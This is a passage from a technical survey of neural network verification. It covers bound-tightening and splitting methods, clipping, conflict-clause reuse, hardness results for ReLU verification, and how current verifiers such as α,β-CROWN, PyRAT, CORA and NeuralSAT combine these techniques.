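When a property is true, the verifier can save time by skipping some intermediate bounds. Along any path through the tree, the bound usually improves with each split until it proves the subproblem. In *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification*, Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026) treat finding that point as a search in a nearly sorted list. Their tool, BMiner, fixes several neurons at once and computes a bound only for the resulting subproblem.

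Suppose a path needs 20 splits. Going down one split at a time takes 20 bound computations after the root. An exponential search could try depths 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32, then use binary search between 16 and 32 to find the exact depth, which takes about ten computations in all. The exact depth matters because each split on the path creates another case that the verifier has to prove, so stopping at depth 32 would leave 12 unnecessary cases. A second version of BMiner estimates the right depth from how fast the bound has been improving.

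The list isn't perfectly sorted, because α,β-CROWN re-optimizes its slopes in each subproblem and can get a worse bound after a split. Ren and colleagues found that on four of their five networks, the bound never got worse along 97% to 99% of the paths. On the fifth, this was true of only 72%, but most of the worsened bounds recovered at the next split. Over 500 problems, skipping levels reduced average verification time by 17% to 30%, and by 44.7% at most.

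### Adding split constraints to the bound

β-CROWN, the method of Wang and colleagues from the previous section, gives each split constraint a multiplier β ≥ 0. For an upper bound, it adds βz if the split turned the neuron on and subtracts βz if it turned the neuron off. The added quantity is never negative inside the subproblem, so the bound remains valid there. Outside the subproblem it can be negative, and this is how the constraint lowers the bound at inputs that no longer count.

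In the backward pass, this changes only one coefficient for each split neuron. The pass then continues to the input as usual, so even many splits add hardly any time.

Consider the case in which both neurons of the two-neuron network are off, and suppose that some other part of a larger network needs an upper limit on x1. The box alone allows x1 = 1. The two splits give x1 + x2 ≤ 0 and x1 − x2 ≤ 0, and a multiplier of 1/2 on each yields

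x1 ≤ x1 − ½(x1 + x2) − ½(x1 − x2) = 0.

This limit is exact because the subproblem is the left-hand triangle of the square. Neither constraint is enough by itself, because (1, −1) satisfies the first and (1, 1) satisfies the second.

A limit like this could show that a neuron with the sum x1 − 0.2 is off, which would avoid a split. β-CROWN can in principle compute such limits for hidden neurons. But a network has far more hidden neurons than outputs, and tuning multipliers for all of them in every subproblem takes too long, so existing tools usually leave the hidden intervals fixed.

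### Clipping

Clip-and-Verify, by Zhou and colleagues, updates the hidden intervals without repeating the full propagation, using linear constraints that the verifier has already computed.

#### Relaxed clipping

Relaxed clipping shrinks the input box. Let the box have centre c and radius r, and let every input that still matters satisfy g·x + h ≤ 0. For each input x_i with a positive coefficient g_i, the constraint implies

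x_i ≤ (−h − Σ (g_j c_j − |g_j| r_j)) / g_i,

where the sum runs over all the other inputs and is the smallest value that their terms can reach. If g_i is negative, the same expression is a lower limit. The verifier keeps it only if it improves on the old one. For a single constraint, the result is the smallest box that contains all the remaining inputs.

With input splitting, the constraint comes from the failed proof. In the two-neuron network, y ≤ x1 + 2 proves y ≤ 2.5 only where x1 ≤ 0.5. Any counterexample must therefore satisfy 0.5 − x1 ≤ 0, and the formula raises the lower limit of x1 from −1 to 0.5. Over this strip, both sums range from −0.5 to 2, and bounding y again gives y ≤ 2.4. This proves the property without a split and takes two bound computations, compared with five when the box was cut along x1.

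The tool clips after splitting a box, so that each half inherits the parent's constraint. On lsnc, a benchmark on the stability of neural network controllers, clipping after the split instead of before it reduced the number of subproblems from 92 million to 66 million.

With neuron splitting, the constraint comes from the neuron's linear bounds. If a split requires z ≥ 0, the linear upper bound on z must also be at least 0. This is an inequality in the inputs, even for a neuron deep in the network. It never excludes an input that belongs to the subproblem, though it may admit some that don't.

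#### Complete clipping

A slanted constraint may leave the box as it is. If the first neuron of the example is off, then x1 + x2 ≤ 0, but x1 and x2 can each still take any value from −1 to 1. Complete clipping applies the constraint directly to each hidden neuron. For a neuron whose sum has the linear upper bound a·x + d, the new upper limit is

min over β ≥ 0 of (a − βg)·c + |a − βg|·r + d − βh.

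Suppose a third neuron has the sum 2·x1 + x2 − 1.5. Over the whole box the sum can reach 1.5, so the neuron is unstable. With the constraint x1 + x2 ≤ 0, the upper bound on the sum becomes |2 − β| + |1 − β| − 1.5. At β = 1 this bound is −0.5, so the neuron is off.

The expression is convex and piecewise linear in β, with breakpoints where an entry of a − βg is zero. To minimise it, the verifier sorts the breakpoints and picks the one where the slope stops being negative. This is the same as the greedy algorithm for the fractional knapsack problem, and it takes O(n log n) time for n inputs.

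With several constraints, the method optimises one multiplier at a time while the others stay fixed, so it no longer guarantees the best limit. For example, when both neurons are off and both multipliers start at zero, changing either one alone can't lower the limit x1 ≤ 1, although setting both to 1/2 gives x1 ≤ 0. A search that stops only at the meeting points gets stuck at x1 ≤ 1.

Such failures seem to matter little in practice. Zhou and colleagues compared complete clipping with Gurobi on one hard ACAS Xu instance, averaging over 30 million linear programs. Clipping took 0.0028 seconds per round on a GPU, while Gurobi, limited to ten simplex steps, took 2.47 seconds, excluding the time to set up each problem in Python. Their mean errors were similar, at 0.00085 for clipping and 0.0007 for Gurobi. Much of the roughly 880-fold difference in time comes from Gurobi's fixed start-up work,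 which makes general solvers a poor fit for millions of small problems. Even a single simplex step took 2.08 seconds.

#### Fewer subproblems

The next table shows the effect on three benchmarks with input splitting. "Relaxed" is the version that clips after splitting, and the times are totals over the proved instances.

| Benchmark | Subproblems without clipping | Relaxed | Complete | Seconds, relaxed | Seconds, complete |
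|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| lsnc | 142.3 million | 66.4 million | 5.3 million | 98 | 84 |
| ACAS Xu | 7.2 million | 2.6 million | 1.5 million | 150 | 169 |
| NN4Sys | 4.4 million | 2.3 million | 2.1 million | 1,166 | 2,846 |

Complete clipping removed 96% of the subproblems on lsnc. It needed the fewest subproblems on every benchmark, but was faster than relaxed clipping only on lsnc. On NN4Sys, it removed few more subproblems than relaxed clipping did and took more than twice as long. On the hard ACAS Xu instance from the Gurobi comparison, α,β-CROWN timed out without clipping but finished the proof in seven to nine seconds with it.

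For image networks, which have many more unstable neurons, Zhou and colleagues apply complete clipping only to those with the highest BaBSR intercept scores. On one CIFAR-10 network, they measured how the number of neurons affects the search:

| Neurons clipped per layer | Properties proved | Average subproblems | Average seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84 | 6,109 | 4.20 |
| 20 | 86 | 4,462 | 4.24 |
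| 50 | 86 | 4,373 | 4.83 |
| All unstable neurons | 85 | 1,882 | 8.23 |

On larger image networks, clipping raised the number of properties that β-CROWN proved from 119 to 126 on CIFAR-100 and from 135 to 140 on TinyImageNet. Adding clipping to BICCOS, which uses cutting planes, raised the number from 121 to 131 on CIFAR-100 and from 138 to 144 on TinyImageNet.

### Learning from failed combinations

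Closing a subproblem shows that no counterexample has its combination of neuron states. NeuralSAT, a verifier modelled on solvers for Boolean logic, records such combinations as "conflict clauses". If neurons 1 and 3 can't both be off in a counterexample, the clause is "neuron 1 is on or neuron 3 is on". Whenever the search later turns neuron 1 off, the clause forces neuron 3 on, without a split or a bound computation. BICCOS writes the same information as a linear inequality and adds it to the bound computation.

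Within one run, a clause is useful only if it omits some of the splits that led to it. Suppose the verifier closed a subproblem with neuron 1 off, neuron 2 on and neuron 3 off. The search never returns to this combination, because its branches don't overlap. But if the proof didn't depend on neuron 2 being on, a clause that omits neuron 2 also rules out the same combination with neuron 2 off.

Even the full combination is worth keeping across several runs, because users often ask a series of similar questions about one network. Verifiers normally start each search from scratch, but *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues, 2026) carries the clauses over from one query to the next. This is sound if the new query is a "refinement" of the old one, meaning that its input region and the set of outputs that would break its property both lie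 within those of the old query. A clause from a proof of y ≤ 2.2 remains valid for y ≤ 2.5, because every output above 2.5 is also above 2.2. Reusing a clause from a proof of y ≤ 2.5 for y ≤ 2.2 would be unsound, because it might exclude a real counterexample with y = 2.3.

The implementation pairs Marabou with the SAT solver CaDiCaL. At each subproblem, Marabou first computes its usual bounds and then passes the known neuron states to CaDiCaL, which checks them against the clauses. CaDiCaL either finds a contradiction, which closes the subproblem, or returns further neuron states that must follow.

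Reusing clauses can help find the largest ε at which an image's label provably stays the same. A binary search tries both larger and smaller values, and each query can reuse clauses only from earlier queries with a larger ε. On 1,000 MNIST images, clause reuse cut the average time from 316 to 234 seconds and raised the number of images solved from 160 to 185.

Input splitting benefits more, because every smaller box is a refinement of the one it came from. Elsaleh and colleagues gave Marabou five seconds for its first attempt at a query, then halved the box after each timeout and allowed 50% more time for the next attempt. Attempts that timed out had still closed some branches and produced clauses that later attempts could reuse. With reuse, the average time for 491 queries about a spacecraft docking controller fell from 84 to 44 seconds. The clauses closed a subproblem or fixed a neuron's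 state fewer than twice per query on average, so each time they did must have saved a lot of work.

The third test, finding a small set of pixels that is enough to determine a traffic sign's label, showed little improvement. Only 70 of the 1,000 images produced any clauses that a later query could use. For those 70, the average set shrank only slightly, from 849 to 844 pixels, but the search reached small sets somewhat sooner.

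## How much splitting the hardest problems require

Tighter bounds and better choices of which neuron to split can shrink the tree of subproblems, but no known method keeps the tree small for every network. There are strong reasons from complexity theory to think that no method can.

### Patterns and regions

Splitting all k unstable neurons gives up to 2^k on-off patterns. Many of these may be empty, because a network with few inputs cannot realise them all.

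In a network with two inputs and one layer of n ReLUs, each neuron switches on or off along a straight line in the input plane. The j-th line crosses the earlier lines in at most j − 1 points, which cut it into at most j segments. Each segment divides one region in two, so the line adds at most j regions. The plane starts as one region, so n lines make at most 1 + n(n + 1)/2. The two lines in the running example reach this maximum of four regions. A hundred lines can make up to 5,051 regions, far fewer than the roughly 10^30 on/off patterns of a hundred neurons.

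With d inputs, the first layer's boundaries are hyperplanes, and n of them divide the input space into at most about n^d regions. The first layer is linear within each region, so the second layer's boundaries are flat there and can cut that region into up to about n^d smaller ones. A network with ℓ layers, the last without ReLUs, therefore has at most about n^((ℓ−1)d) regions.

For ACAS Xu, with five inputs and six layers of 50 ReLUs, a slightly more careful count gives at most 2,369,936 pieces per layer and about 10^38 regions in all. This is far fewer than the 10^90 possible patterns, but far more than the 421 star sets that Tran and colleagues needed for one network and input region. This count doesn't help for image networks, because a layer of n neurons with at least n inputs can produce all 2^n patterns.

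*Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2026) gives an algorithm based on the region count. It lists the regions layer by layer, then solves a linear program for each region and each output constraint. Its running time is about n^((ℓ−1)d) times a polynomial in the size of the network's description. This is polynomial when the number of inputs d and the number of layers ℓ are fixed, but for ACAS Xu the exponent is 30.

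### From 3-SAT to a network

The standard evidence that verification is hard comes from 3-SAT. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses such as "x1 or x2 or not x3", and the problem is to find true-or-false values that satisfy every clause. 3-SAT is NP-complete, so a polynomial-time algorithm for it would give one for every problem whose solutions are quick to check. Most computer scientists believe no such algorithm exists (the conjecture P ≠ NP).

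SAT ReLU, a benchmark in the 2026 competition, consists of 3-SAT formulas rewritten as networks with one hidden layer. The following construction produces networks of the size and form that Ladner and colleagues describe.

Let 1 stand for true and 0 for false. The clause "x1 or x2 or not x3" becomes a single neuron,

h = ReLU(1 − x1 − x2 − (1 − x3)) = ReLU(x3 − x1 − x2).

If the clause is false, which happens only for x1 = x2 = 0 and x3 = 1, then h is 1. For the other seven combinations it is 0. The first output is

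y1 = 1 − (the sum of h over all clauses),

so y1 ≥ 1 exactly when every clause is true.

But the network's inputs can take any value between 0 and 1. If they are all 1/2, the three terms of each clause add up to 1.5, every h is 0, and even an unsatisfiable formula appears to be satisfied. A second gadget excludes such inputs. For each variable, two more neurons compute

b = ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x − 1),

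which equals x up to 1/2 and 1 − x above it. This is zero only at 0 and 1. The second output, y2, is the sum of these terms, and the condition y2 ≤ 0 forces every input to be 0 or 1.

A counterexample is an input with y1 ≥ 1 and y2 ≤ 0, and the property holds exactly when the formula is unsatisfiable. A formula with v variables and c clauses needs a network with v inputs and c + 2v hidden neurons. The benchmark has 50 satisfiable and 50 unsatisfiable formulas with up to 100 variables and up to five times as many clauses as variables, so each network has at most 700 hidden neurons. Because the organisers know each answer, they can also use the benchmark to find bugs in a verifier.

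A verifier that took polynomial time on all networks that encode 3-SAT formulas would solve 3-SAT in polynomial time. In branch and bound, computing linear bounds for one subproblem takes polynomial time, so if a polynomial-time splitting rule always needed only polynomially many subproblems, P would equal NP.

Given the right activation pattern, one linear program is enough to find a counterexample to a false property. No comparably short evidence is known for true properties in general, which fits with the very large proofs that Marabou sometimes produces.

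Katz and colleagues published the NP-completeness proof in 2017 together with Reluplex, and Marco Sälzer and Martin Lange later corrected flaws in it. The original result covered networks with one hidden layer but allowed any number of outputs. Froese, Grillo and Skutella (2024) proved hardness for one hidden layer and a single output in *Complexity of Deciding Injectivity and Surjectivity of ReLU Neural Networks*. Their result applies to every input region that contains at least a small ball, so choosing a small ε doesn't remove the difficulty in general. Networks without added constants illustrate why, because multiplying their input by 0.001 also multiplies their output by 0.001. Everything such a network does far from zero therefore also happens, at a smaller scale, near zero.

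### Networks with few inputs

Many controllers have only a handful of inputs, but listing their regions can still take a long time. For a network with d inputs and one hidden layer of n neurons, it takes time of order n^d, so each extra input multiplies the time by n. With 1,000 neurons and five inputs, that is about 10^15 steps, whereas an algorithm that took 2^d · n² steps would need 32 million. A problem is "fixed-parameter tractable" in d if some algorithm solves it in time f(d) multiplied by a fixed power of the problem's size, where f can be any function.

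In 2026, Froese and colleagues proved that, under a standard assumption, verification is not fixed-parameter tractable in the number of inputs, even for networks with one hidden layer. Their proof starts from the problem of finding a "clique" in a graph whose nodes have k colours. The clique must contain one node of each colour, and every two of its nodes must share an edge. The corresponding network has one input per colour, however large the graph is.

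Each node gets a whole-number code, chosen so that no two pairs of codes have the same sum (1, 2, 4 and 8, for example). The network's output is a sum of narrow spikes of height 1, each built from three ReLUs. An input adds 1 to the output if it equals the code of a node of its colour. A pair of inputs adds another 1 if their sum equals the sum of the codes of two connected nodes of those colours.

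Suppose the red nodes have codes 1 and 2, the blue nodes have codes 4 and 8, and the only edge joins 1 and 8. The input (1, 8) scores 3, with one point for each node and one for the sum 9. The input (1, 4) scores 2, because no edge has the sum 5. In general, the maximum score is k + k(k − 1)/2 if the clique exists and at least 1 lower if it doesn't. A verifier can therefore determine whether the clique exists by checking whether any input scores above a threshold between these values.

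This clique problem is W[1]-hard, and the standard assumption, written FPT ≠ W[1], is that no W[1]-hard problem is fixed-parameter tractable. W[1] is the first in a series of classes of presumably increasing difficulty. Froese and colleagues showed that a network with ℓ layers can express problems that are hard for W[ℓ−1], so depth adds difficulty even when d is small.

If the number of layers is unlimited, verification is NP-hard even for networks with a single input. Such a network can have exponentially many linear regions. For example, the function 2·ReLU(x) − 4·ReLU(x − 1/2) rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0 as x goes from 0 to 1. Applying it m times in a row takes 2m neurons and produces 2^m linear regions on that interval.

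Even approximating a network's maximum within a constant factor is NP-hard in the worst case, as Froese and colleagues proved for any such factor. If the network has no added constants, its output at the zero input is 0, so its maximum over a box around zero is either 0 or positive. Any approximation within a constant factor would have to distinguish these two cases, which is already hard. Fast bounding methods can therefore give valid bounds, but they can't guarantee a given relative precision on every network.

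The same paper connects verification to the zonotopes used in set propagation. For a network with one hidden layer and no bias terms, the neurons with positive output weights define one zonotope and those with negative output weights define another. The output is how far the first zonotope extends in the direction of the input, minus how far the second does. The first zonotope lies inside the second if and only if the output is never positive, so checking whether one zonotope contains another is as hard as verifying that the output is never positive.

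### What the refuted hypothesis changes

Froese and colleagues also concluded that listing all the regions is essentially optimal. They showed that if the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) is true, no algorithm's exponent can grow more slowly than d. ETH states that every algorithm for 3-SAT with n variables needs at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case, for some constant c > 0.

Their paper is dated 3 September 2026. In October, OpenAI refuted ETH. Its algorithm solves 3-SAT in time

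2^(O(n · log log n / √(log n))),

multiplied by a polynomial in the formula's size, as Lance Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). The exponent grows slightly more slowly than n, which is enough to contradict the hypothesis. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) presents an independent refutation. Both companies have computer-checked proofs.

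The claim that region enumeration is optimal has therefore lost its support. It may still be true, since a false hypothesis can have true consequences, as Fortnow points out. The existence of a faster algorithm for 3-SAT does not imply that there is one for verification.

The W-hardness results rest on FPT ≠ W[1], which ETH implies but which can be true even though ETH is false. Researchers still rely on this assumption. Siam (2026), in *Strong Backdoor to Forests is FPT*, proved new W[1]-hardness results in November. For a separate claim about running time, Siam did not assume ETH and instead showed that a much faster algorithm for the problem would also give a 3-SAT algorithm faster than the new ones. A similar argument might recover a weaker version of the optimality claim for verification. NP-hardness depends only on P ≠ NP, which is still open.

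The refutation doesn't provide a faster verifier. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm is plain exhaustive search on every formula with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, which includes every formula that fits in a computer's memory. Fortnow predicts in *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that no version of the algorithm will beat conflict-driven clause learning, the method behind practical SAT solvers such as CaDiCaL.

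Even in theory, the improvement for 3-SAT doesn't automatically carry over to other NP-complete problems. Fortnow's example is the travelling salesman problem, which needs too many extra variables when rewritten as 3-SAT. Network verification probably has the same difficulty, since expressing a network's arithmetic as true-or-false clauses also takes many extra variables.

### Noise on the weights

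The networks in these proofs have carefully chosen weights. In the SAT ReLU construction, a satisfying input meets the conditions y1 ≥ 1 and y2 ≤ 0 with equality, so a tiny change to one weight can change the answer. Such hard networks might be rare, and a little random noise might make them easy to verify. A similar analysis of random noise explains why the simplex method is fast in practice, although it can be very slow on specially constructed problems.

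*Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026) considers networks whose weights and constants are chosen by an adversary, between −1 and 1, and then each receive independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation 2^−11, or about 0.0005. No sound and complete verifier can have polynomial expected running time on all such noisy networks, unless randomised algorithms can solve every NP problem in polynomial time. This holds even for networks with one hidden layer.

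The proof uses a clause gadget with a wide safety margin. Let p, q and r be the values of a clause's three terms, with 1 − x for a negated variable. The gadget has four neurons and computes

(2/3)·[ReLU(p − 1/2) + ReLU(q − 1/2) + ReLU(r − 1/2)] − ReLU((p + q + r − 1)/3).

For inputs of 0 and 1, the gadget outputs 1/3 if the clause is true and 0 if it is false. For example, if two terms are true, the first part is 2/3 and the second subtracts 1/3. The network adds up the outputs of the gadgets for all m clauses. Soltanalian proved that rounding every input to 0 or 1 never lowers the total, so this network needs no second gadget to exclude fractional inputs.

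If the formula is satisfiable, the maximum output is m/3. By a known theorem, it is NP-hard to distinguish satisfiable formulas from those in which every assignment violates at least a tenth of the clauses. In the latter case, the maximum output is at most 3m/10. A threshold halfway between 3m/10 and m/3 leaves a margin of m/60 on each side.

The number of weights also grows in proportion to m, but at this noise level, the noise in them changes the output by less than about 0.009m on average, while the margin is about 0.017m. The probability that the noise changes the answer is at most e^(−m/8), which shrinks as formulas grow and is below 0.04% for 64 clauses. A verifier that was fast on the noisy networks would therefore solve the original formulas with high probability.

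### What this means for trained networks

The proofs of these theorems use networks whose weights encode formulas or graphs, and training may never produce such networks. The theorems also concern how running time grows with network size, not how long any particular network takes to verify. So none of them shows that ordinary trained networks are hard to verify, and Soltanalian explicitly makes no such claim.

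If the standard assumptions are correct, the theorems rule out a complete verifier that is fast on every network. A tool that is fast on one set of networks may therefore be slow on another. Ladner and colleagues report that α,β-CROWN timed out on 5% of 60,000 properties, even on networks trained for provable robustness.

Splitting is guaranteed to stay manageable only if the network has some special feature, such as a small number of unstable neurons. With k unstable neurons, a verifier has to solve at most 2^k linear programs, one for each pattern of active and inactive states. For 20 unstable neurons, that is about a million, however many stable neurons the network has. Practical verifiers often solve far fewer, as Tjeng and colleagues' solver did on MNIST networks with hundreds of unstable neurons.

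## How current verifiers combine the three techniques

A complete verifier probably can't be fast on every network, so current tools try their fastest methods first. They use splitting or an exact solver only on the problems those methods don't solve.

### The common pipeline

Most tools run some version of the same five stages. For the two-neuron network and the property y ≤ 2.5, the stages work out as follows:

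| Stage | Answer it can give | What it passes on | Two-neuron network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient attack | violated | nothing that a proof can use | highest output found is 2 |
| Fast bounds | proved | an interval for every neuron | y ≤ 4 with boxes, y ≤ 3 with linear bounds |
| Tighter bounds | proved | narrower intervals and tuned slopes | still y ≤ 3 |
| Splitting | proved or violated | the subproblems still open | y ≤ 2 in all three final cases |
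| Exact solver | proved or violated | – | maximum of 2, at (1, 1) |

Verifiers run the attack first because a short run of gradient steps often disproves a false property. If the attack fails, it produces nothing that the later stages can use.

Every later stage, including the exact solver, uses the intervals from the bounding stages, so one wrong interval can invalidate the final proof.

On a small network, the exact solver can replace the verifier's own splitting instead of following it. Bright, a verifier from the University of Kent, combines splitting with exact solving by passing individual subproblems to an integer-programming solver under certain conditions. Agate, an early-stage tool by David Shriver, runs an attack in parallel with interval bounds and input splitting, and needs only one of the two to succeed.

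SuperSimple stops after the third stage, so its results give an idea of how much the first three can do. In the regular track of the 2026 competition, it found 85% as many counterexamples as α,β-CROWN but only 27% as many proofs, according to the counts that Ladner and colleagues published. Part of the gap may come from hardware, because SuperSimple ran without a GPU. Still, the difference between the percentages suggests that splitting helps mostly when the property is true.

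If a search runs out of time before the verifier closes every subproblem, the worst bound among the subproblems is still valid for the whole region, as Wang and colleagues point out. In the two-neuron network, a single cut along x1 lowers the linear bound on y from 3 to 8/3. This doesn't prove y ≤ 2.5 and would earn no points in the competition, but it may be enough for a user who only needs a reasonable upper limit.

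### One image through α,β-CROWN

α,β-CROWN, which a team at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign now leads, follows the pipeline closely. Consider a query from the competition's CIFAR-100 benchmark. The network has several million parameters and sorts small colour photographs into 100 classes. The input box allows each of the 3,072 pixel values to change by up to ε, and the tool has about 100 seconds to determine whether the label can change.

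The property has 99 parts, one for each wrong label. Each part requires that label's score to stay below the correct label's score. A proof has to cover all 99 parts, but an input that violates any one of them is a counterexample.

The tool first uses projected gradient descent to search the box for an image that the network mislabels. If it finds one, it returns the image and stops. The organisers then run the network on that image to confirm the violation.

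If the attack fails, CROWN's backward pass computes an interval for each hidden neuron and an upper bound on each of the 99 differences between a wrong label's score and the correct label's score. A bound below zero rules out that wrong label. This step may rule out the labels that score far behind the correct one, and only the remaining labels go on to the next stage.

α-CROWN then tunes the slopes of the lower lines, both for the hidden neurons' intervals and for the final bounds. The tool normally keeps the resulting intervals for the rest of the run.

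#### The search

Branch and bound starts with the whole input box, the stored intervals and the labels that are still open. In each round, the tool takes a batch of subproblems and chooses an unstable neuron to split in each, by default with filtered smart branching. All subproblems keep the same input box and differ mainly in which neurons' states they fix.

The GPU then bounds the batch at once, using β-CROWN's multipliers to account for the fixed neurons. Subproblems whose bound is not below zero go back on the list for another split.

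Since 2025, α,β-CROWN has also used Clip-and-Verify to tighten some of the stored intervals. The inequalities g·x + h ≤ 0 that clipping derives from the splits also provide a quick test for some empty subproblems. If

g·c + h − |g|·r > 0,

where c is the centre of the box and r its radius, then no image in the box satisfies the inequality, and the tool can close the subproblem immediately.

The tool can also add cutting planes. On moderately sized networks, it can use GCP-CROWN, which gets its cuts from an integer-programming solver. The CIFAR-100 networks are too large for that solver, so the tool uses BICCOS on them.

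For much smaller networks, α,β-CROWN can skip its own search and give Gurobi the entire problem in the big-M encoding, along with α-CROWN's intervals.

#### What the later stages add

Zhou and colleagues tested the search with and without its newer additions. The table gives the percentage of images proved robust, with ε = 0.3 for MNIST and ε = 2/255 for CIFAR-10. The last column gives the highest percentage any verifier could reach, given the known counterexamples.

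| Network | β-CROWN | With solver-generated cuts | With BICCOS | With BICCOS and clipping | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, CNN-A-Adv | 71.0 | 71.5 | 76.0 | 76.0 | 76.5 |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-A-Adv | 45.5 | 48.5 | 48.5 | 48.5 | 50.0 |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-A-Mix | 42.0 | 47.5 | 48.0 | 48.0 | 53.0 |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-B-Adv | 47.0 | 49.5 | 51.0 | 51.5 | 65.0 |

Cuts account for nearly all of the extra proofs. Adding clipping to BICCOS mostly saved time on these networks. On CNN-B-Adv, for example, the average time per proved image fell from 10.8 to 7.7 seconds. But that network still has the largest share of undecided images, with 13.5% neither proved robust nor shown to have a counterexample.

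On the CIFAR-100 benchmark, the full combination proved 131 of the 168 queries that could still be true. The successful proofs took 8 seconds on average, against a limit of 100 seconds. Most of them must have finished well before the limit, so a moderately longer limit would probably not have helped much with the other 37 queries.

### When α,β-CROWN splits inputs

α,β-CROWN usually splits the input box for networks with few inputs. Zhou and colleagues did so for ACAS Xu, which has five inputs, for the lsnc controllers, which have six, and for NN4Sys. They split neurons for the image networks above. There is no sharp limit on the number of inputs for input splitting, since some NN4Sys queries have as many as 308.

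The practicality of input splitting depends more on the number of inputs than on the size of the network. The competition's cGAN benchmark, for instance, has image-generating networks with up to 68 million parameters but only five inputs. A verifier can split the ranges of five inputs repeatedly, but a network that large may have too many unstable neurons to split one by one.

With input splitting, each subproblem is a smaller box, so the backward pass needs no β multipliers. If the bound on a box doesn't prove the property, the tool cuts the box in two and clips both halves.

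On small networks, this loop is very fast. With relaxed clipping, the tool processed roughly 670,000 boxes per second on lsnc. Harder control problems can need billions of boxes. Zhou and colleagues also tried to prove the stability of a simulated quadrotor's controller, with a time limit of three days:

| Version | Quadrotor | Quadrotor, larger region |
|---|---|---|
| No clipping | timeout | timeout |
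| Relaxed clipping | 58 hours, 2.6 billion boxes | timeout |
| Complete clipping | 22 hours, 1.1 billion boxes | 29 hours, 1.5 billion boxes |

For the larger region, only complete clipping finished the proof within the limit.

### Star sets in nnenum and NNV

Some tools rely mainly on set propagation and use exact splitting only as a last resort. nnenum, from Stony Brook University, is built on star sets and runs on CPUs. Finding a neuron's range in a star set requires solving linear programs, so nnenum first tries approximations that need less computation, including zonotopes and, more recently, DeepPoly-style linear bounds. When these aren't precise enough, it splits the star set at an unstable neuron and continues with both parts.

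On the two-neuron network, none of these approximations proves y ≤ 2.5, so nnenum would have to split. They save time only if they prove a property, or part of it, before splitting produces many pieces.

By default, nnenum solves its linear programs with GLPK, a free solver. Kaulen and colleagues report that users can also choose Gurobi. nnenum supports fewer types of network than α,β-CROWN. Its developers added some support for the skip connections of residual networks only in 2026, when they also reduced the memory it needs for convolutional layers.

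NNV, a MATLAB toolbox from Vanderbilt University, arranges similar methods in a fixed order:

1. It runs the network on a set number of sample inputs to look for a counterexample.
2. It propagates a heavily relaxed star set.
3. If that fails, it uses a tighter relaxation, with zonotopes as a filter to reduce the number of linear programs.
4. If that fails too, it propagates exact star sets where the network allows it.

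The team chooses the starting stage separately for each benchmark, so a small network may go straight to the exact method.

For networks too large for the methods above, NNV has a mode that uses conformal inference, a statistical method that draws conclusions from sampled inputs. The toolbox's documentation, VeriVITAL's *NNV*, describes the result in terms of coverage and confidence. For example, the computed output range might cover 99.9% of the inputs drawn from the region, with 99% confidence. This can be useful, but it isn't a proof in the sense used here, because the remaining 0.1% could contain a counterexample. This mode is also the only part of NNV that runs on a GPU.

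The same group entered a Python successor called n2v in 2026. It keeps the star sets and zonotopes but works directly with PyTorch, which many researchers use to train their networks.

### Zonotopes in PyRAT and CORA

PyRAT, from the French research institute CEA-List, propagates several kinds of zonotope and combines this with branch and bound. It splits inputs on smaller networks and ReLU neurons on larger ones.

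One of PyRAT's rules for choosing an input, ReCIPH, relies on the coefficients that relate the inputs to later values. The running example shows why these are useful. Its output zonotope is

y = 1 + e1 + 0.5·e3 + 0.5·e4,

where e1 stands for x1, and e3 and e4 are the errors from the two ReLUs. The symbol for x2 has cancelled, which suggests cutting x1 first. Two cuts along x1 are then enough to prove y ≤ 2.5, as they were with linear bounds.

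Shared noise symbols also help with queries about several networks. If two networks receive related inputs, PyRAT can express both inputs with the same symbols, which preserves the relation between them through the layers.

PyRAT's developers care about rounding errors, but they may have given up some protection against them for speed. In 2025 the tool ran on a machine with 64 processor cores and no GPU, and it was described as sound under floating-point arithmetic, with no mention of hardware. In 2026 it ran on a machine with a GPU, and it was described as sound only "on CPU". The guarantee may still apply to some of the 2026 runs, since that machine also has 32 processor cores.

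CORA, from the Technical University of Munich, propagates large batches of zonotopes on a GPU. It can split inputs and neurons in the same step. Unlike other verifiers, it also works backwards from the unsafe outputs to shrink the input set. *Out of the Shadows* (2025), by Koller, Ladner and Althoff, introduced this technique.

The technique works because the input and output zonotopes share noise symbols, so a condition on the output is also a condition on the input. In the running example, a counterexample must satisfy

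1 + e1 + 0.5·e3 + 0.5·e4 > 2.5.

Since e3 and e4 are at most 1, this requires e1 > 0.5, and e1 is the same as x1. All counterexamples must therefore lie in the strip where x1 is between 0.5 and 1. Propagating a zonotope for this strip gives

y ≤ 1.6·x1 + 0.8 ≤ 2.4,

which proves the property without a single split. Relaxed clipping finds the same strip and the same bound from linear bounds, so the two tools have arrived at much the same idea with different types of set.

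In larger networks, one round of the procedure may remove only part of the input set, and CORA can repeat it before or after a split. *Out of the Shadows* reports that the procedure significantly reduced the number of splits and made CORA competitive with the five best tools of the preceding competition.

### SAT and SMT search in NeuralSAT and Marabou

NeuralSAT, from George Mason University, organises its search like an SMT solver. One part makes assumptions about which neurons are on or off, and the theory solver checks whether the network could still violate the property under those assumptions. The theory solver uses linear bounds on the network and solves linear programs with Gurobi.

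To prove y ≤ 2.5, the search could start by assuming that neuron 1 is off. The upper bound on y is then 2, so NeuralSAT records that neuron 1 must be on in any counterexample. It shows in the same way that neuron 2 must be on. With both neurons on, the bound is again 2, and there are no assumptions left to withdraw, so the property holds.

NeuralSAT uses the same bounds as ordinary neuron splitting, but it also records a conflict clause for each case it closes.

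NeuralSAT's developers emphasise that it runs on all kinds of benchmarks without tuning. Many other teams choose settings for each benchmark in advance, which makes their results harder for an ordinary user to reproduce on a new network.

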